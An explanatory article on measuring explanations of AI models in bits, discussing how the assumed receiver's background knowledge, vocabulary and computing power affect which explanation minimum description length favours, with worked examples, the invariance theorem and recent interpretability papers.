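# The receiver in description-length measures of AI explanations

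## What it means to measure an explanation in bits

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. An explanation can be a sentence about what one part of a neural network responds to, a diagram of connected parts, a short program, or a table of numbers. Two explanations often fit the same behaviour about equally well, so researchers need another way to choose between them. Several methods involve measuring each explanation's length in bits, the zeros and ones of a digital message, and choosing the shorter one.

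Counting those bits requires an assumption about what information the receiver already has, because the message must supply the rest. The receiver could be a specialist, a member of the public, another AI model or a computer program, and a short phrase that is enough for one may need to be spelled out for another. Researchers disagree about how often changing the receiver changes which explanation is shortest.

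### Why prefer the shorter explanation

Occam's razor is the advice to choose the simpler of two accounts that fit the facts equally well. The advice is vague because people disagree about what is simple. Information theory, the mathematics of messages, provides a way to measure simplicity numerically. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* starts from the observation that any regularity in data lets a sender describe the data in fewer symbols, so finding a pattern is equivalent to finding a way to compress the data.

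Grünwald illustrates this with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole string. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s. A code that exploits this imbalance can compress it to roughly 7,200 bits, but no further unless the string has another pattern.

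Random strings resist compression because short messages are scarce. No code can shorten even one in a million of all strings of a given length by more than 20 bits. A large saving is therefore good evidence that the pattern is real, but only if the code existed before the data. Anyone can invent a code afterwards in which the single digit 1 stands for the string that turned up. *The Message Paradigm*, a short web tutorial, illustrates this condition with a transmitter and a receiver who meet to draw up a code book while all data are still hypothetical. The transmitter sees data only after they part.

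*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives a different reason for brevity, which is that people can read and remember only so much text. It therefore treats shortness as necessary, but not sufficient, for an explanation to be interpretable. This argument applies only to human receivers, whereas the argument from compression concerns whether a pattern is real and works for any receiver who has agreed on the code in advance. Papers that measure explanations in bits often rely on both arguments, but an explanation short enough to show that a pattern is real may still be too long for a person to read and remember.

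### Bits, codes and priors

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Four bits can pick out one item among 16 equally likely ones, and eight bits one among 256. When some messages are likelier than others, a good code gives the likely ones short strings and the unlikely ones long strings. Take three messages, a, b and c, with the strings 0, 10 and 11. No string is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where a message ends. Message a costs one bit, and b and c cost two each. The code is ideal for a receiver who expects a half of the time and b and c a quarter of the time each. It follows a general rule:

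length in bits = −log2 P(message)

Here P(message) is the probability the receiver assigns to the message before it arrives. Halving this probability adds one bit to the message's length. If the receiver assigns a message zero probability, its length is infinite, which in practice means the code book has no entry for it.

The rule also works in reverse, so any such code implies the probabilities for which it would be the best code. A four-bit string implies a probability of 1/16, and an eight-bit string implies 1/256. Because probabilities cannot add up to more than one, a code that gives some messages short strings must give others longer ones.

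A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing the evidence. The minimum description length (MDL) rule prefers the hypothesis that allows the shortest total message. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that this rule in a sense replaces an unknown prior with one that depends on the code. A code and a prior express the same assumption, so a researcher who picks a code also picks a prior, perhaps without noticing.

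Wallace was a computer scientist who had developed minimum message length, a close relative of MDL. In *How to do Inductive Inference using Information Theory* (1993), he described a sender who knows the data and the background, and a receiver who knows only the background. In this setup, the prior is the probability that the receiver would give the hypothesis before learning anything about the data.

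### Sending the model, then the data

Most data are too messy for a hypothesis to reproduce exactly. The usual remedy is a two-part code, in which the message contains a model followed by the data encoded using that model.

L(data) = L(model) + L(data given model)

L stands for length in bits. Wallace's example is a table of measurements, each row giving the mass of a small object, the force on it and its acceleration. A sender could transmit all three columns, but one who has noticed that force equals mass times acceleration can send a shorter message in two parts. The first part is a short program that multiplies two numbers and adds a correction. The second part holds the masses, the accelerations and the corrections. The corrections are small because the law is nearly exact and the instruments are fairly accurate. For Wallace, the two-part message counts as an explanation only if it is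 shorter than the original table, and the best explanation is the shortest.

Both terms are in bits, so a sender can trade one against the other. A more elaborate model takes more bits to send but leaves fewer errors to correct. The best model under MDL is the one with the smallest total.

*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) explains that the second part of the message is enough if the receiver already knows the hypothesis. Otherwise the sender must transmit the hypothesis too, in a code agreed on beforehand. When the model assigns probabilities to the data, Grünwald finds only one reasonable code for the second part, the one that follows those probabilities. The first part has no such natural code. The same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, and Grünwald warns that this could make the whole procedure arbitrary. *A Probabilistic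 Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation* (Li, 1998) calls the choice of code subjective and ties it to prior knowledge. Statisticians have had good success in removing the arbitrariness for some families of models, but an explanation in English does not belong to any of them.

### When the data are a neural network

Interpretability researchers try to explain computer models. A neural network processes an input layer by layer, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as a word's part of speech from the activations. To measure probing in bits, they again treat it as a message. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021), Alice sends labels to Bob, and both already have the activations. A sparse autoencoder,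 or SAE, is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary of "features". *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) counts the bits needed to send the result. A circuit is a part of a network, including its connections, that researchers think produces one behaviour.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-part code to explanations of networks in general. Here the "data" in the formula is what the network computes, and the "model" is the explanation. L(model) is the complexity of the explanation, measured as the number of bits it takes to state it in terms a person can follow. L(data given model) is the number of bits it takes to correct the explanation until it matches what the network does. Gauderis and colleagues call this second term faithfulness,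 though a larger value means a less faithful explanation.

A scientist with noisy measurements has to weigh an explanation's error against its complexity. Someone studying a network has its exact numbers, so Gauderis and colleagues instead set a limit on the error and look for the least complex explanation within it. They also concede that complexity is subjective and depends on the interpreter's goals, priors and computational capabilities.

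Suzuki and Wang prove that the correction term generally cannot fall to zero for a capable system if the explanation is to stay short. Their inequality adds the length of a completely faithful explanation to a measure of the AI's prediction error. Ignoring small terms, this sum is at least the complexity of the environment in which the AI operates. A chatbot that does well in a complicated world therefore has no explanation that is both short and completely faithful. What a readable explanation may leave out depends on who will use it.

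### An invented example

Suppose that an SAE feature is active whenever a text contains a form of the verb "to be", and almost never otherwise. Explanation A is "copula verbs". A copula is a verb that links a subject to a description of it, and in this example the term covers only the forms of "to be". Explanation B lists the words: am, is, are, was, were, be, been, being. Anyone who understands both explanations will make the same predictions from either one, so the corrections take the same number of bits, say 300. The two messages can therefore differ in length only in their first part.

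A linguist thinks in grammatical categories and gives A a probability of 1/16. A layperson rarely comes across the word "copula" and gives A only 1/4096. Both give the list a probability of 1/256.

| Receiver | A: "copula verbs" | B: the list of words | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguist | 1/16, or 4 bits | 1/256, or 8 bits | A |
| Layperson | 1/4096, or 12 bits | 1/256, or 8 bits | B |

With the corrections included, explanation A takes 304 bits for the linguist and 312 for the layperson, while B takes 308 for both. A is therefore better for the linguist and B is better for the layperson, which is called a ranking reversal. The network is the same for both receivers and the two explanations are equally accurate, so the reversal is due entirely to a single probability that differs between the receivers.

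Changing the receiver can easily reverse the ranking of two explanations when they fit about equally well, and A and B are equally accurate. A large difference in fit can outweigh the effect of the receiver. If the list had left out "being" and the omission had added ten bits of corrections, B would take 318 bits for either receiver, and A would be shorter for both.

The numbers also apply only to a layperson who knows the term, even if they rarely expect to see it. For someone who has never heard of a copula, A has probability zero and therefore no finite length. The sender must then either use the list or explain the word.

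### The cost of teaching

Explaining the word takes bits once, then saves bits each time the word is used. Suppose a definition of "copula" takes 20 bits, after which the layperson handles the term as the linguist does, at 4 bits per use. If the sender refers to this set of verbs n times, perhaps because many features in the network involve them, A takes 20 + 4n bits and B, the list, takes 8n. For a single use, A takes 24 bits and B takes 8. They tie at 40 bits after five uses, and A is shorter from the sixth use on. By the hundredth use, A has taken 420 bits and B 800.

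The 20 bits are teaching bits, which the sender transmits once to give a receiver a concept, a dictionary or a model that it lacks. Wallace described the same thing with a computer as the receiver. A very simple machine has no built-in multiplication, so every explanation that relies on multiplication must begin with a routine of a few hundred bits. After sending the same routine many times, one would sensibly build a new machine with multiplication built in. Later machines could add division, sines and cosines, and each addition would make later explanations shorter. Building in multiplication changes the machine's prior, because hypotheses that use multiplication then take fewer bits to state.

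In the discussion after the lecture, Wallace applied the point to people. A physicist may have a compact explanation for some observations that a hunter-gatherer would find unintelligible. The hunter-gatherer might need a different and less powerful explanation, or might have none at all if there are few observations, because a message that has to teach the physics needs a lot of data before the physics saves more bits than it takes to teach.

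An explanation's length therefore depends on how many other explanations the same receiver will get. It also depends on whether the method counts the bits needed to define the explanation's terms. A method that counts 4 bits for "copula verbs" and leaves out the definition assumes that the receiver already knows it.

### The receiver in 1993

When MDL entered neural network research, the receiver was explicit. In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and several colleagues wrote a group of papers that derived training methods by imagining a message sent to a receiver. These papers were early but not the first, since they built on work from 1992 on coding a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

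In *Developing Population Codes By Minimizing Description Length*, Zemel and Hinton worked with autoencoders, networks that turn each input into an internal code and then rebuild the input from it. They defined the goal of learning as minimising the total number of bits needed to communicate the inputs to a receiver, and they divided this total into three parts. The code-cost is the number of bits needed to send the internal code of each input. The model-cost is the number needed to send the instructions that turn codes back into inputs. The reconstruction-error is the number needed to correct errors in the rebuilt inputs.

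Their paper is about population codes, in which many units respond to the same thing in overlapping ways, as cells in some parts of the brain do. One experiment used 100 internal units and eight-by-eight-pixel images, each showing a simple shape at a random position. Every unit had a place on an abstract two-dimensional map. Sending 100 activity levels one by one would take many bits. If the active units always form a bump of standard shape on the map, the sender can instead give the two coordinates of the bump's centre, and the receiver can work out the activity levels from those. Any departure from the standard shape takes extra bits to send, and during training this penalty pushes the activities towards that shape. After 25 passes through 400 examples, each unit responded to objects in one limited area that matched its place on the map.

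Two coordinates are enough only for a receiver who already has the map and knows the shape of the bump. The network learns the map during training, so in a real transmission someone would have to send it, together with the weights that rebuild the image. Zemel and Hinton recognised a model cost but could leave it out because they were not actually sending any bits. The quantity they minimised includes the misfit of the bump and the reconstruction error, but nothing for teaching the receiver how to decode.

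In a companion paper, *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, Hinton and Zemel ignore the model cost because it is a one-time cost and they assume there is enough data to make it negligible. In the copula example, this means assuming that n is very large. The paper also illustrates the trade-off between the other two terms. Excluding the weights, a network that described each image of a simple curve by four separate choices needed about 7 bits for the code and 18 for the reconstruction. A network with the same number of units but only one choice per image needed 4 bits for the code, 3 fewer, but 36 for the reconstruction, 18 more.

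The third paper, Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, has a different kind of receiver, one who sees only the questions, while the sender also sees the right answers. The sender trains a network, transmits its weights, and then transmits the difference between the network's answers and the right ones. The two must share a prior over the weights before the sender transmits anything. If that prior is a bell curve of fixed width centred on zero, meaning that the receiver expects small weights, the number of bits needed to send the weights is proportional to the sum of their squares. Engineers already used this penalty, known as weight decay, to keep networks simple.

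*Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network* (Hinton and Zemel, 1996) describes the communication game as only a device for deriving a training objective. For that purpose, an imaginary receiver with convenient knowledge does no harm. Assuming the receiver has that knowledge is a larger assumption when someone offers the shortest message to a person as an explanation.

### How receivers differ

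The copula example depends on a difference in vocabulary. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) define interpretability relative to a target entity, which may be an expert, a group of people or another AI. They develop their theory for a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed stock of symbols, a way of giving each a meaning, and limited time or computing power. The meanings matter as much as the symbols. A linguist who counts "seem" and "become" as copulas would find explanation A just as short as before but would draw wrong predictions from it, so corrections in the second part of the message would cancel the saving in the first.

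The receiver's background knowledge also affects which description a sender would choose. Most English speakers can expand "forms of 'to be'" into the eight words, though a beginner would need the list. A sender who knew that the receiver could expand the phrase would probably choose it over both A and B. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for explainable AI, draws on philosophy and psychology for the general point that recipients' beliefs, expectations and background knowledge shape an explanation.

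Computing power is easier to overlook, because the standard formulas assume it. It matters because a short rule does not shorten the explanation for a receiver who cannot work out the rule's consequences. Wallace's receiver has to multiply, while Hinton and van Camp's has to rerun the sender's entire learning algorithm to recover some of the bits in their scheme, which no human reader could do. The invariance theorem limits how far the shortest descriptions in two general-purpose programming languages can differ in length, but it does not limit how long the receiver must compute. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the usual measures of complexity assume unlimited computation and so describe humans poorly.

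A count of bits does not reflect the limits of human memory, because bits add up at a constant rate. An explanation of 1,000 bits counts as ten times as long as one of 100, but a person may manage the shorter one and be unable to follow the longer one at all. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which can be well defined and still be beyond any human reader. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists brevity among the most common proxies for interpretability and gives limited mental capacity as the reason. It adds that only tests with people can measure interpretability itself.

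Receivers also differ in what they want from an explanation. Barbiero and colleagues mention extracting knowledge from a model, controlling it, simulating its output, verifying its decisions and debugging a failure. Which errors matter depends on the purpose, so the purpose affects the correction term as well as the length. Gauderis and colleagues also define the measure of error relative to the interpreter. In the example of the invented feature, an engineer who wants to switch it off for certain English words needs those words and may prefer the list. A researcher who wants to guess whether it will also respond to the German "ist" gets more help from "copula verbs", and for that researcher the two explanations are not equally accurate.

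## The view that the choice of receiver makes little difference

Receivers that differ in all these respects may still agree on which of two explanations is shorter. Teaching a receiver what it lacks takes a fixed number of bits, like the 20 bits that define "copula", no matter how much the sender transmits afterwards. A theorem about computers generalizes this observation and limits how much the choice of receiver can affect description length.

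### The invariance theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. This length depends on the machine that runs the program, so K_U(x) stands for the complexity of string x on machine U. A universal machine can imitate any other machine when given a description of that machine. General-purpose programming languages such as Python and Lisp count as universal machines here.

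Suppose a sender has a short program for x that runs on machine V, but the receiver is machine U. The sender can first transmit an interpreter, which is a program that makes U behave like V, and then the original program. The interpreter has the same length whatever x is, so x takes at most that many extra bits on U. The argument also works in the other direction, with a second interpreter. If c is the length of the longer interpreter, then for every string x:

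|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Grünwald credits Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin with independently proving the invariance theorem in the 1960s. The constant c in the theorem is the length of the instructions needed to teach one receiver the other's language. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of Lisp and Python, where a single constant limits the difference between the lengths of a string's shortest descriptions in the two languages, whatever the string.

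The same notes mention an exception. A universal machine might accept its data only as a row of 1s, so that the number 5 becomes 11111. A number that takes 20 binary digits could then need about a million 1s. Such a machine can still run every program, but no constant bounds the extra length. The theorem therefore requires machines that also accept data in a compact form.

Receivers may also have background knowledge. Suzuki and Wang state the theorem for two machines with the same background information, and the constant then depends on neither the string nor the background. This version does not cover two receivers with different backgrounds. The sender can add whatever one of them is missing, but the length of that addition has no general limit.

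### What the theorem implies for rankings

Let A and B be two explanations written out as strings. Going from machine U to machine V can lengthen A by at most c and shorten B by at most c. If A is shorter than B by more than 2c on U, it must therefore be shorter on V too:

K_V(A) ≤ K_U(A) + c < K_U(B) − c ≤ K_V(B)

Suppose c is 100 bits, and A takes 500 bits on U while B takes 750. On V, A takes at most 600 bits and B at least 650, so A still takes fewer. If B took only 650 bits on U, A might take 600 bits on V and B 550, reversing the ranking. The exact margin needed to rule out a reversal is the sum of the two interpreters' lengths, which can be much less than 2c when one of them is short.

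The theorem is most useful for long messages, because c stays the same as the messages grow. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) quotes Kolmogorov's own estimate that reasonable choices of machine would differ by "hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands of bits". He concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes. A novel of that size takes millions of bits even when compressed, so a difference of a few hundred hardly matters. If one account of a large neural network saved 100,000 bits over another, a constant of this size could not reverse the ranking.

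Suzuki and Wang draw the broader conclusion that the value of Kolmogorov complexity does not essentially depend on the machine. *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, a paper about grammars, extends the claim to the MDL rule, calling its measure of complexity invariant to the language of representation. It also quotes Herbert Simon's opposing remark that the complexity of a structure depends critically on how we describe it. Both claims can be right, because the theorem limits the effect of the description language to c bits, and Simon's remark applies whenever c bits are enough to matter.

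### How large the constant is

Published figures for c come mostly from very small languages. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, wrote interpreters for two minimal programming languages and measured their length in bits. Lambda calculus builds every program from functions, and combinatory logic does the same with only two basic operations. A machine that runs lambda calculus can run combinatory logic with a 124-bit interpreter. An interpreter for lambda calculus written in lambda calculus takes 210 bits. For comparison, Tromp cites a universal Turing machine designed by Roger Penrose whose description takes 5,495 bits. He also reports that the computer scientist Leonid Levin wanted a measure of complexity that would differ from other natural measures by a few hundred bits at most.

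These figures support Kolmogorov's estimate for simple languages designed to be compact. A receiver with more built-in features takes a longer program to imitate. *LambdaLisp*, an interpreter for a practical version of Lisp with features such as text strings and 32-bit integers, fills 42 pages when written in lambda calculus. In the other direction, an ordinary computer can run lambda calculus with a much shorter interpreter of 521 bytes, or 4,168 bits.

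Even the smallest of these constants is large next to a typical explanation of a single feature. At eight bits per character, "copula verbs" takes 96 bits, and the list of eight words, with its commas and spaces, takes 312. A 124-bit interpreter is longer than the first explanation. If c were 124 bits, the theorem would guarantee the ranking only for gaps over 248 bits, and the gap here is 216 bits.

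The theorem does not limit the size of c. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives an extreme example using a string of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal machine almost certainly needs about a million bits of input to print it. Müller defines a second machine that prints this string when its input is 0 and, when its input starts with 1, runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, since it can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit of input, but it needs only one bit to print the string. To imitate the second machine, the ordinary machine must be given the million tosses.

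Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains how this fits with the theorem. The difference per symbol shrinks towards zero if one fixes two machines and then looks at longer and longer strings, but it can be anything if one fixes the string before choosing the machines. Someone comparing two explanations of one network is in the second situation, because the explanations exist before the receiver is chosen. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which proposes a formal "language of thought" for short sequences, calls the dependence on the machine a fundamental problem at that scale. Grünwald makes a similar point about small data sets, where the winning hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of a programming language's syntax. His practical form of MDL uses narrower codes chosen with knowledge of the subject, which amounts to choosing a receiver deliberately.

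### The search for a natural machine

Müller's second machine looks contrived, and the theorem would regain much of its practical value if there were a principled way to exclude such machines. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest assembly language, the basic instructions of a computer processor, as a "rather unbiased" choice. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) leaves open whether a natural universal machine exists.

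Müller tried to identify the natural machines from how machines imitate one another, on the idea that unnatural ones should be hard to imitate. He imagined a random walk in which a universal machine reads a random bit and from then on behaves like some other machine, which reads the next bit, and so on. If the proportion of visits to each machine stabilized, the most visited machines would be the natural ones. He proved that these proportions never stabilize over the set of all machines, because there are endless chains of machines, each very likely to turn into a slightly modified copy of itself, and the walk can follow one of these chains forever.

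The walk settles for some restricted sets of machines, but Müller found that none of these sets stands out as the right one. One can take any good set, systematically swap the strings its machines print, and get another set that works equally well. He argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine would fail because of the same ambiguity. Calling assembly language natural therefore relies on something outside the mathematics, such as what engineers have found convenient to build.

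Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, uses a string of ten zeros to illustrate the problem. On a "natural" machine, endless zeros have a shorter program than ten zeros followed by ones. On a machine he calls "gruesome", the reverse is true. The name alludes to Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which describes things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Which pattern is simpler depends on the machine's built-in operations. Neth considers the search for a natural machine inconclusive so far.

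### Why people fit the theorem badly

A person with a pencil, enough paper and unlimited time could carry out any program, so in principle the theorem covers people. In the proof, however, the receiver runs everything through an interpreter, and a program that finishes within an hour on one machine may take years through an interpreter on another. With a time limit, the short program may be useless to the second receiver, and the guarantee about lengths no longer holds.

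Printing an explanation is also different from understanding it, since a machine can print "copula verbs" without containing a definition of a copula. One could instead measure the complexity of the predictions that an explanation leads to, because Suzuki and Wang also define Kolmogorov complexity for functions. But "copula verbs" and the list of words lead to the same predictions, so they count as the same function and have the same complexity on any given machine. The theorem then can't be used to rank the two wordings, although a reader still has to be given one of them.

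More data may not bring real receivers into agreement either. Solomonoff prediction gives higher probability to strings with shorter programs. Predictors based on different universal machines almost surely converge as they see more data, but no computer can run them exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every string. Neth shows that versions a computer can run lose the guarantee of convergence. Each must give zero probability to some sequence that a computer could generate, and two of them may rule out different sequences. They could then disagree forever, and more shared evidence could even increase their disagreement. A long enough message is therefore not guaranteed to bring receivers into agreement, though Neth's argument does not show that such disagreement is common.

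### Dividing the length between model and reader

Gauderis and colleagues take a different approach, which does not require a small constant. They divide the length of an explanation into a part that depends only on the model and a part that depends on the reader, then look for conditions under which shortening the first part is safe.

They draw a network as a diagram, with boxes for computations and wires for the values that pass between them. The same network can be drawn in many ways, from one large box to many small ones, and each drawing is a decomposition. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and what each box computes. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe how to translate the boxes' computations into terms the reader understands. It grows with the distance between the boxes and the reader's own concepts.

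total length = representation complexity + interpretation complexity

Gauderis and colleagues prove that the shortest description of the explanation can never exceed this total, because a receiver who has the wiring, the boxes and the rule for translating them can work out the explanation. The total is only an upper limit. The explanation may be much shorter, and lowering the limit does not necessarily shorten the explanation. The proof also assumes a receiver who can carry out the translation however long it takes. Human readers often cannot, and Gauderis and colleagues name epiplexity, a measure for observers with limited computing power, as a possible replacement for standard complexity.

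Their worked example is a small classifier that takes 64 numbers as input and scores two animals and two colours. They allow 8 bits for each parameter and 16 bits for each box or wire. The classifier takes 2,096 bits when drawn as a single box. It takes 1,824 bits when drawn as several boxes with an unnecessary connection from the part that scores animals to the part that scores colours. Removing that connection reduces the total to 1,744 bits.

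The figure of 16 bits is itself an assumption about the receiver. Gauderis and colleagues say the specific constants matter less than the direction of the change, but different constants can also change the direction. The last column below recalculates their example for a receiver who is unfamiliar with diagrams and needs 80 bits for each box or wire.

| Decomposition | Boxes and wires | Bits for parameters | Total at 16 bits each | Total at 80 bits each |
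|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single box | 3 | 2,048 | 2,096 | 2,288 |
| Colour and animals entangled | 10 | 1,664 | 1,824 | 2,464 |
| Colour and animals separated | 9 | 1,600 | 1,744 | 2,320 |

At 80 bits, the single box is the shortest. Removing the unnecessary connection helps whatever the number of bits, because it reduces the number of both wires and parameters. Breaking up the single box helps only a receiver who needs few enough bits to read diagrams. Once the code is fixed, representation complexity therefore depends only on the model, but fixing the code already partly settles who the receiver is.

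### When a shorter representation helps the reader

A decomposition can be compact and still consist of parts that nobody recognises. Gauderis and colleagues therefore state a parsimony criterion. A new decomposition with a shorter representation does not raise the total number of bits if and only if it saves at least as many bits in representation as it adds in interpretation.

In an invented example, a new decomposition reduces representation complexity from 1,000 bits to 800. Its parts are less familiar than the old ones, so interpretation complexity rises from 100 bits to 250 for an expert and to 400 for a layperson.

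| Reader | Old total | New total | Better decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 | 800 + 250 = 1,050 | New |
| Layperson | 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 | 800 + 400 = 1,200 | Old |

The new decomposition saves both readers 200 bits, but interpreting it takes 150 more bits for the expert and 300 more for the layperson. It is therefore shorter overall for the expert and longer for the layperson. This difference could disappear if the layperson also studied a second model built from the same parts. Counting each interpretation once, the two models would take 2,100 bits with the old decomposition and 2,000 with the new one.

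Applying the criterion requires a value for interpretation complexity, which is hard to measure without people. Gauderis and colleagues observe that recent research has mostly succeeded in reducing representation complexity and has explored interpretation complexity less. They also point to practical evidence that compressed models are often easier to interpret. This is possibly because networks succeed by exploiting the same regularities that people use to understand a task.

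### Explanatory optimism

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state this expectation as a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence whose powers of explanation fall within a certain class, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. The opposite possibility is that networks depend heavily on "alien concepts", which affect their behaviour but have no workable translation into human terms.

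The conjecture is modeled on universal machines, any of which can simulate any other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would like a theory in which some intelligences can likewise understand any other intelligence of their class. They leave defining the class and proving the conjecture to future work, and they offer no arguments that it is true.

Even if the strong form is true, the receiver may still matter. The strong form assumes that people have enough time, good explanations, memory devices and other tools. It concerns whether humans can understand a concept at all, while description length measures how much information they need to understand it. If an expert can grasp a concept from ten bits and a layperson needs a year's course, both can understand it, but its description length is much greater for the layperson. Similarly, the invariance theorem guarantees that translating between receivers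 adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large.

### A code that follows the reader

Gauderis and colleagues build the optimistic expectation into the code. A code expresses the same assumption as a prior, so the code can give short descriptions to the kinds of representation they expect people to find interpretable, such as those with few active parts or a clear hierarchy. The code is comonotonic if, whenever one decomposition's representation is no longer than another's, its interpretation is also no longer than the other's. Under such a code, shortening the representation can never lengthen the total.

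This guarantee follows almost directly from the definition. The difficult part is finding a code that tracks what readers find easy, and the theorem does not provide one. The paper states that none of its formal results assume explanatory optimism. If a network has no decomposition that is easier to interpret, the search for a shorter representation under a comonotonic code will also fail, so the code will not produce a false success.

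The code in the invented example is not comonotonic, because the new decomposition has a shorter representation but a longer interpretation for both readers. A comonotonic code would have to give it a longer representation than the old one, since both readers find its parts harder. Neither reader would then prefer it, not even the expert, for whom it saved 50 bits under the original code. Comonotonicity is enough to protect readers from harmful compression, but it also excludes some compression that would help one of them.

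A single comonotonic code can serve many readers if they all put the decompositions in the same order of difficulty, even if the number of bits differs greatly from reader to reader, as it does for the expert and the layperson here. Readers who disagree about the order need different codes. If a physicist finds a network easier to understand as a combination of waves, and a programmer finds it easier as a list of if-then rules, the physicist's code must give the waves a shorter description than the rules, and the programmer's must do the reverse.

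## The view that the receiver is the person who must understand

A code can be fitted to the reader only if somebody knows what the reader finds easy, and many researchers think the measurement should start by finding that out. They study AI systems to help people understand them, so they consider an explanation that no person understands a failure, even if a computer can decode it from very few bits.

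A computer can restore every character of a file from its zipped version, but *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* observes that it is not obvious that the zip file gives anyone a better understanding than the original. On this account, explanations are compressions that help someone understand. The best explanation therefore depends on the concepts and priors the interpreter already has, and on the forms of explanation they find easy.

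In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) show this dependence in their notation by writing the description length of an explanation E as |E|_B, where B is the background theory used to count the bits. If the receiver is the person who must understand, B is what that person knows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that different measures of simplicity may rank explanations differently. Parsimony, for example, counts the entities an explanation posits. It would probably favour "copula verbs" over the list of eight words for every reader, because the phrase names only one category.

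Concern with audiences predates this notation. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) proposed asking to whom a system is interpretable instead of whether it is interpretable. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) proposed judging interpretations by their relevance to a human audience as well as by two kinds of accuracy. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) lists several definitions of explainability, all of which mention both the people affected and the need to compress the model into "digestible chunks".

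### Explanation as two-way communication

*Position* (Ayonrinde, 2025) describes interpretability as two-way communication between a model and an interpreter. A good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to the interpreter and effectively communicated. Ayonrinde argues that mechanistic interpretability, which looks for causal explanations of what happens inside networks, focuses mainly on faithfulness and could improve by also considering the reader and the process of communication.

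The two terms of the two-part code can cover faithfulness and, if the receiver is the reader, understandability. Neither covers effective communication, because the receiver in information theory decodes every message perfectly. Human readers skip sentences and misread diagrams, and *GFGE* notes that two people may interpret the same display differently.

A sender therefore needs some reply from the reader. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) gives the example of a senior radiologist who receives a machine's diagnosis of an X-ray and an explanation. The radiologist can confirm it, refute it or ignore it. Only confirming or refuting it can indicate that the explanation was intelligible, and neither is conclusive. The paper applies similar tests in the other direction, counting a human's explanation as intelligible to the machine if the machine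 confirms it, refutes it or performs better because of it.

The right message also depends on what the reader already believes about the system. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) breaks an agent's model into components and searches for a set of messages about them that makes the agent's plan interpretable to the human. Components the human already understands correctly need no message. The agent can sometimes also change its behaviour so that there is less to explain, which someone explaining a finished network cannot do.

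Ayonrinde instead proposes changing the reader by using the AI's representations to teach people new concepts. One method, pre-explanation learning, teaches the concepts before the explanation begins. The other, mechanistic Socratic explanation, teaches them through questions and answers. In terms of description length, both use bits on teaching so that later messages can be shorter. In pre-explanation learning, the sender must choose the concepts in advance and may include some the reader never needs, while in a dialogue the sender can wait until the reader needs a concept before teaching it.

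### New words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines need new words for each other's concepts. Kim called for a shared human-AI language in a 2022 talk. According to AIhub's *ICLR2022 invited talk round up 2 beyond interpretability* (2022), she expected it would probably not look like any human language and that different tasks would need different languages.

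The argument starts from the premise that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently, even where they seem to share a concept. Researchers at OpenAI found a single activation that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. The familiar name is short, but wrong predictions based on it could add back the length it saves. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) likewise treats communication as depending on whether concepts with the same name mean the same thing, or something similar enough, to both sides.

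Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing words are not enough. They accept that a longer description combining those words may exist for any concept, but think it would be too cumbersome for regular use. Without the word "house", for example, people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one. A single word also combines easily with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

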